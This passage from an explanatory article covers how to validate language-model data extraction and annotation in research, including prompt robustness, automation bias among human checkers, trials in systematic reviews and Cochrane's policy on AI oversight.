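Researchers who can't wait for a new model can still disclose every combination of model, prompt and settings they tried, with the result of each. Readers will judge a significant difference that appeared in 3 of 40 configurations very differently from one that appeared in 38.

A stricter approach is to register a set of reasonable prompts in advance and report the estimate from each. Suppose ten registered prompts all show a gap between two parties in the same direction, ranging from 3 to 7 percentage points. The wording then affects the size of the gap but not its direction. If the gap ranged from −4 to 6 points, the direction would also depend on the wording, and the team would have no stable finding to report.

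Thomas and her co-authors object that researchers can choose which robustness checks to run and publish, so several agreeing prompts may be as selective as a single one. Registering the list of prompts in advance, or having software write the paraphrases, answers much of this objection, but neither deals with errors that the prompts share. In the replication, requiring two prompts for the same model to produce the same false difference reduced the share of hypotheses open to manipulation only from 69.7% to 59.0%.

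*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) proposes reporting a single figure, inter-prompt reliability, based on how often each pair of equivalent prompts gives the same labels. A low figure is a useful warning, but researchers still need the separate estimates from each prompt when the figure is high, because even with 99.5% agreement, a result can be statistically significant under one prompt and not under another.

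When some texts have no clear answer, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. The lower bound counts every ambiguous text as negative, and the upper bound counts every one as positive. Suppose 30% of the texts in one group and 34% in another are clearly positive, and a further 10% of each group are ambiguous. The true share is then between 30% and 40% in the first group and between 34% and 44% in the second, so the second group's share could be anywhere from 6 points lower to 14 points higher. Researchers couldn't tell which group has the higher share, and would have to define their labels more clearly before drawing a conclusion. To avoid reviewing every text by hand, they can use disagreement between several models to predict which texts are ambiguous, then correct the prediction with a random sample that people have checked.

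## What expert checking catches, what it misses and what it costs

Most remedies for a model's errors depend on subject experts, and what they find depends on how the researcher sets up the check. An expert may review every output or only those that software flags as doubtful. Alternatively, the expert may label a random sample or the whole dataset without seeing the model's outputs.

Suppose an extractor returns 1,000 values and 100 of them are wrong. In this invented example, the software flags 200 values, including 60 of the errors. A reviewer who sees the model's answers notices 70% of the errors, and an expert who works from the papers alone makes no mistakes.

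| What the expert does | Values handled | Errors found | Errors left | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews every output | 1,000 | 70 | 30 | 7% |
| Reviews only flagged outputs | 200 | 42 | 58 | 4.2% |
| Labels a random sample, outputs hidden | 200 | about 20 | about 80 | about 10% |
| Labels everything, outputs hidden | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 10% |

Reviewing every output removes most of the errors, but the number of corrections is not the model's error rate. If e is the true error rate, c the share of errors that the reviewer catches and w the share of correct values that the reviewer wrongly changes, then

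share of values changed = e × c + (1 − e) × w

A reviewer who changes 7% of the values may have caught 70% of the errors made by a model that is wrong 10% of the time, or all the errors made by a model that is wrong 7% of the time. The record of changes looks the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how many errors the reviewer missed. The expert edits to the simplified terms in the patient-question study have the same limitation.

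Reviewing only flagged outputs takes less work but misses errors that don't trigger a flag. If the software flags values on which two models disagree, reviewers don't see the mistakes that both models make. In the table, 40 of the errors are among the 800 values that nobody reviews. Choosing which outputs people see can also change the mistakes they make. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that withholding some of a model's predictions reduced the harm from wrong advice overall but led to more false negatives.

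An expert who labels a random sample without seeing the model's outputs can give an unbiased estimate of the error rate, because every value is equally likely to be selected and the model's answers cannot influence the expert's. If the estimate from 200 labels is 10%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 14%. Checking a sample corrects few of the errors, though, so a team that needs clean data must also review the rest.

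Having experts label everything shows where each error is, but it takes as much work as not using a model. Experts also make mistakes, and each one looks like a model error until someone rechecks the paper.

### When people see the model's answer first

Reviewers miss errors partly because the model's answer influences their own. This can happen through anchoring, the tendency of a first piece of information to pull later judgements towards it, or through automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

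Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how GPT-4's suggestions affect human labelling in a preregistered experiment with 410 online workers. The workers labelled quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, choosing from 20 themes, and five people labelled each quote. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels, either as plain text or already highlighted on the form.

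| | No suggestions | GPT-4's labels shown |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between majority labels and GPT-4's | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotes labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The last two rows of the second column come from the workers who saw the suggestions as plain text. GPT-4's labels did not change, so its F1 score rose only because the reference labels now more closely matched them. The theme of basing decisions on data went from the least common personal reason for vaccination to the joint second most common, so a study of why people get vaccinated would have reached a different conclusion.

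The experiment shows that the assisted labels could no longer serve as an independent test of the model. It doesn't show that they were worse, because the task was subjective and some suggestions may have pointed workers to themes they had overlooked. Workers also took longer with the suggestions, at 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 seconds without them, although some of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

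Anchoring would also weaken the statistical corrections described earlier. In the calibration example, a gap of 2.5 points between the human and grader labels raised the estimate from 47.0% to 49.5%. If the human labelers had seen the grader's labels and accepted half of its mistakes of each kind, the gap would have been 1.25 points and the corrected estimate 48.25%.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested a task closer to data extraction, asking 2,784 people to check suggested values for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Some participants had to enter the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, and this extra work made them accept more wrong suggestions. A form that takes one click to accept a value but more work to reject it will therefore make a model look more accurate than it is. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent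 effect. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or other demographic details did, and people sceptical of AI caught more errors.

### Whether subject expertise protects the checker

*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) reports a small experiment in which four experts in international policy assigned 20 topics to the paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's labels in view. Their average agreement with GPT-4 (kappa) was 0.44 when they worked alone and 0.72 when they could see its labels.

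The experts read 96 words per minute alone and 225 with the suggestions, an increase of 133.5%. That calculation leaves out one expert who was delayed by interruptions and was slower with the suggestions than without them. Including that expert would cut the increase to about 64%. The effect on agreement also varied, from 55 points for one expert to less than 3 for another. Each expert read a different interview with the suggestions than without them, so differences between the interviews may explain part of the change. Four people are too few to say how strongly experts in general anchor on a model, but the result gives no reason to assume that they don't anchor on it.

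Medical experiments are larger, and some compare levels of experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Accuracy, suggestion right | Accuracy, suggestion wrong | Gap (points) |
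|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Experience reduced the effect considerably, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These gaps are probably larger than the harm from bad advice alone, because correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the first column. The run of ten correct suggestions also encouraged trust, but a reviewer who has just approved fifty correct values in a row has a similar reason to trust the next one.

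*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect among 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate at a rate of about 7%, though the experts' overall accuracy improved. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but not more common. More experienced experts relied less on the system.

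A common measure of anchoring in numerical estimates is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the system suggests 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the pathologist has given the system's estimate a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the system's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own. Giving independent advice equal weight is often sensible and may be why accuracy improved, but it distorts the measurement of the system's error. If the true figure is 40%, the system is wrong by 20 points, but a researcher who treats the pathologist's final answer as the truth will record an error of only 10.

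Whether checking is part of an expert's normal work may matter as much as what the expert knows. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. In all four, experts did a task that fitted their jobs. The few other studies with such experts did find the bias, but the evidence for it was much weaker. The survey suggests that paid online workers had little reason to examine the advice properly. Bonuses didn't help in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, which suggests that money alone isn't enough of a reason.

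Other studies are also mixed:

- *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. The estimated odds of following wrong AI advice were 61% lower for the cadets (95% interval, 19% to 81% lower). The groups differed in many ways, so their training may not be the reason.
- *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared physicians who received some erroneous model advice with others whose advice was free of errors. The newsletter AI-Rx puts the scores of the error-free group at 84.9% and those of the other group 14 points lower, although all the physicians had received training in using AI.
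- *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary clinics, found that software could hardly tell the notes of physicians who had a model's assessment from the notes of those who had none. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it could easily miss a few accepted errors.

Expertise therefore gives partial protection. None of these experiments tested trained reviewers checking trial data, so their percentages don't show how many errors a review team's own experts will miss. The team can find out by inserting known errors into the outputs and counting how many the reviewers correct.

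### A trial inside six systematic reviews

Model extraction checked by a person can match ordinary human work, because people also make mistakes. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods within six ongoing systematic reviews. In one arm, versions of Claude from 2.1 to 3.5 Sonnet extracted the data and a person verified them, while in the other, people did all the work. Adjudicators who did not know which method produced each answer compared 9,341 data elements from 63 studies.

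| | Claude, checked by a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| True positive rate | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors, share of all elements | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Checked extraction was a median of 41 minutes faster per study than extraction by people alone. It left roughly 13 errors among the 148 or so elements in each study, compared with 16 for people alone, and about four of the errors were major under either method. Omissions were the most common error with both methods. A checker who only confirms the values on a form will not notice a result missing from it, so the instructions should include looking for missing items.

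The two-point advantage in accuracy is less certain than it looks. The published confidence intervals are as narrow as they would be if all 9,341 elements were independent, but elements from the same paper share a layout, an extractor and a checker. The adjudicators also had to use judgement to classify errors, and the researchers found it hard to track time consistently. The trial supports the claim that checked extraction is faster than human extraction and about as accurate. These figures don't show how accurate Claude was before the check, or how many of its mistakes the checkers caught.

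A similar study, described in *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), will test a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 trials involving children. It will also repeat some extractions after a week and a month, and ask the model to find its own errors. A single error rate is not enough because errors differ in their consequences. The study defines an inconsequential error as one that probably would not affect how anyone interprets the data, a minor error as one that might, and a major error as one that would lead to inaccurate conclusions if nobody corrected it.

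#### Cochrane's platform trial

Models change faster than most trials can report, so Cochrane has planned a study that borrows its design from the adaptive platform trials that tested COVID-19 treatments. *Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocol. Several AI tools share one human-only control group, and the researchers can drop a weak tool or add a new one after an interim analysis without restarting the study.

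The trial covers about 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. It starts with two commercial tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, and has five more in reserve, according to Cochrane. The tools will screen abstracts and full articles and extract data. Besides accuracy and time, the researchers will measure how stable the answers are and whether errors change a review's findings. This last measurement matters most when model-made data are used as evidence, because a tool with many harmless errors may be safer than one with a few errors in the main result.

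The researchers also had to decide how accurate a tool must be to stay in the trial. Reviewers have no agreed standard for this, so the team drew on a survey of the field and on expert advice. The team's 2026 publications describe the design but give no comparative results, so it is not yet known from CESAR how much checking a tool needs.

### What an expert can see that a lay checker cannot

A careful person without medical training can confirm that a number appears in a paper. The more dangerous errors often involve a real number with the wrong meaning. Suppose a trial of 100 patients reports an average fall in blood pressure with a standard error of 1.2, and the extractor enters 1.2 as the standard deviation. The true standard deviation is 1.2 × √100 = 12. Software for meta-analysis would divide the wrong value by √100 again and get a standard error of 0.12. In the usual method, a trial's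 weight is

weight = 1 / standard error²

so this trial would receive 100 times the weight it should. A lay checker who finds "1.2" in the paper's table may approve the value. A statistician would probably notice that a standard deviation of 1.2 is implausibly small for blood pressure.

Judgements about a whole literature need even more knowledge. McGuire (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, tested six AI tools using a published review of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern, and the review's 102 articles. Three tools received all the articles and had to separate those that discussed the plume substantially from those that mentioned it in passing. All three found the 18 substantial articles, but they also classified 40% to 79% of the other 84 as substantial. Only about 21% to 35% of the articles that each tool called substantial were correctly classified.

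Two experts on the subject then assessed summaries by the same three tools without knowing which tool had written which. They found the summaries largely accurate but with little insight and some unsupported claims, misquotations and exaggerated statements of consensus. Anyone with the articles could check the quotations, but a checker would need to know where the field disagrees to recognise that a summary exaggerates consensus.

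Experts' time is expensive, so it makes sense to divide the work. Trained assistants can check publication years, countries and the wording of quotations, and experts can check outcomes, measures of spread, risk of bias and evidence direction. With a clear codebook, assistants can also check some of the items that would otherwise need an expert. An assistant who knows to look for the label "SE" or "SD" beside each number can catch the error in the blood pressure example.

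### The case against checking everything

Data extracted by people are a less reliable standard for checking a model than the word "verification" suggests. In *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026) cite evidence that about 15% of the data items that people extract for systematic reviews contain errors, most of them minor. In the human-only arm of Gartlehner's trial, 11% of the items were wrong. If a model makes fewer errors than one unaided person, replacing its answers with that person's will make the data worse.

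Even a review of the model's answers can do harm when those answers are already good. From the earlier formula, a reviewer corrects e × c of the values and spoils (1 − e) × w of them. The review improves the data only if

e > w / (c + w)

A reviewer who catches 70% of errors and wrongly changes 1% of correct values adds more errors than they remove when the model's error rate is below about 1.4%. If a model is wrong on 10% of 10,000 values, this reviewer removes 700 errors and adds 90. If a newer model is wrong on only 1%, the same reviewer removes 70 and adds 99. The threshold is higher for a tired reviewer, who catches fewer errors and wrongly changes more correct values.

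The models in Gartlehner's trial are far weaker than current ones, so this situation may already be common for simple items. But a team needs a blind sample to know whether its model's error rate is below the threshold, and it needs a separate rate for each type of item, because a model could be wrong on 0.5% of publication years and 8% of standard deviations. Requiring reviewers to quote the passage that justifies each change should also reduce the number of correct values they spoil, although the extra effort may discourage them from making changes, as it did in the experiment by Beck and colleagues.

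Checking also uses up time that the model saves. On 3 December 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’* (2026) reported a paper by researchers at Oxford and Imperial College London, according to which AI could make literature reviews nearly 20 times faster. If a model did a task in a twentieth of the usual time but checking took a quarter of it, the whole process would be

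1 / (1/20 + 1/4) ≈ 3.3

times as fast. Fixed costs matter too. A team that spends 20 hours writing and testing prompts, and then saves 41 minutes per study, needs about 29 studies to recover the time. Small reviews may gain nothing.

These objections are a good reason to stop assuming that a complete human review is safer. Researchers still need human labels, because the argument for doing without a reviewer depends on an error rate that only human labels can establish.

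### What to use as the reference when experts differ

A team should check that people agree with each other before comparing a model with them, as *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024) recommends. If they disagree, the right response depends on whether the source paper contains a single answer.

To check a fact, such as the number of patients in the treatment arm, the team should return to the original paper. A third expert can compare the answers with the paper without knowing which came from a model. In the planned study of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the checker will delete phrases that could reveal the method, such as a note that the average age was unavailable and the median is given instead. Majority voting is a poor substitute because two people who misread a confusing table can outvote one who read it correctly.

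The planned study's adjudicator will look only at items on which the two methods disagree. This saves a lot of work, but any mistake that both methods make in the same way will count as correct. With error rates of 9% and 11%, as in Gartlehner's trial, if the errors were unrelated, both methods would be wrong on about 1% of items, and they would make the same mistake on fewer. People and models both tend to make mistakes on confusing papers, so the true figure is probably higher. It could be estimated by also adjudicating a random sample of the items on which the methods agree.

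Experts may still disagree about a judgement, such as how strongly a study supports a causal claim, after rereading the paper, as the experts' differing scores in the breast cancer virus study suggest. They can first discuss the item, since some disagreements come from an oversight or a vague definition. If they still differ, the team should keep every expert's answers and repeat the analysis with each set. The disagreement matters to a finding only if the finding changes depending on whose answers are used, and a model that closely matches one expert doesn't remove that problem.

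Lizheng Shi, a professor at Tulane University, argues in AJMC's *Who Gets to Decide the Gold Standard in AI-Systematic Literature Reviews* (2026) that a transparent, well-documented process can serve as the gold standard instead, because people already tolerate some error in work done entirely by humans. This is reasonable for deciding whether a review is acceptable, since reviewers judge human work largely by its methods, but statistical correction requires knowing the number and direction of the errors. A fully documented process can still have a higher error rate in one condition than in the other.

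### What Cochrane and its partners require

Cochrane requires double extraction for outcome data and considers it highly desirable for all other data, according to the protocol for the Claude Sonnet 4.6 study. Teams with less time often have one person extract the data and another verify it. Gartlehner's trial used this arrangement with a model in place of the first person.

In November 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all publish systematic reviews, set out a common policy on AI. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) permits review authors to use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. They must use it with human oversight, and they remain responsible for everything in the review.

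Authors must declare any AI that makes or suggests judgements, which includes extracting data, assessing the risk of bias, rating the certainty of evidence and writing plain-language summaries. They should report:

- the tool, its version and the dates of use
- which parts of the review it affected
- the evidence that it works well enough for this particular review, including any pilot
- how they verified the outputs
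- its limitations, and any financial or other interest they have in it.

They should also publish the prompts, outputs and code where possible, and describe their planned use of AI in the review's protocol. The statement builds on RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of recommendations for reviewers, publishers and developers of AI tools.

The policy sets no maximum error rate and does not require a person to check every output. Under it, authors should weigh the likely effect of errors against the time and resources available. According to the policy, AI is expected to improve on current practice in some cases. For example, when a single person screens abstracts for a rapid review, the estimated risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study is 13%, and a model acting as a second reviewer could reduce it.

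This flexibility suits tasks with very different risks, but it also lets a team that labelled 300 items blind and a team that skimmed a spreadsheet both claim "human oversight". Readers can tell the two apart only if the authors report who checked what, whether the checker saw the model's answer first and how many errors the check found.

Oversight was still required in late 2026. Cochrane's training sessions in October and November, including *Building and evaluating AI tools*, taught the RAISE recommendations to developers and to review teams that write their own prompts. The paper that Times Higher Education reported in December also concluded that human oversight would still be needed to ensure scientific accuracy, despite the gain in speed.

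### Deciding what to check

A team with limited expert time can choose its checks by combining each field's measured error rate with the damage an error there would do. The table below gives an invented example for a meta-analysis of 60 two-arm trials.

| Field | Values | Error rate in blind sample | Share of errors that would change the result | Damaging errors expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 120 | 5% | 50% | 3.0 |
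| Patients analysed | 120 | 2% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Funding source | 60 | 10% | 5% | 0.3 |

The last column is the product of the other three. The model is wrong most often about funding, but an hour spent checking standard deviations will prevent far more damage than an hour spent checking funding. The procedure has six steps.

1. Before running the model, list how the analysis uses each field. Replace some values with plausible mistakes, such as a standard error in place of a standard deviation or a result from the wrong arm, and rerun the analysis. This gives a rough estimate of how often an error would change the conclusion.

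2. Have experts label a random sample of items without seeing the model's answers, with enough items from each condition for the comparison the study will make. Settle disagreements from the source, and calculate the error rate separately for each field and condition. Omissions count as errors.

3. Where an error could reverse the main finding, have an expert extract every value independently and compare the results with the model's. Outcome data in a Cochrane review need two independent human extractions in any case, under its existing rule.

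4. Where errors would do moderate damage, have an expert review every output next to the passage it came from, unless the blind sample shows that the error rate is already below the reviewer's own break-even point. Make rejecting a value as quick as accepting it, and insert some known errors to measure how many the reviewer catches.

5. Where errors would do little damage, accept the model's values and publish the measured error rate. If that rate is high, rewrite the prompt and test it on new items, or drop the field.

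6. Apply the same checks to every condition. If the model is wrong on 10% of items in both groups and experts clean up only one of them, the checking itself creates differential error. Flags can do this too, if the software flags more items in one group than in the other.

After the corrections, a second blind sample from the finished dataset shows roughly how many errors remain. If experts find none in 100 randomly chosen values, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. For the 120 standard deviations in the example, that would be three or four wrong values, enough to matter if one of them gives a trial 100 times its proper weight. The team should therefore also check every number behind the trials with the most weight in the analysis, whatever the sample shows.
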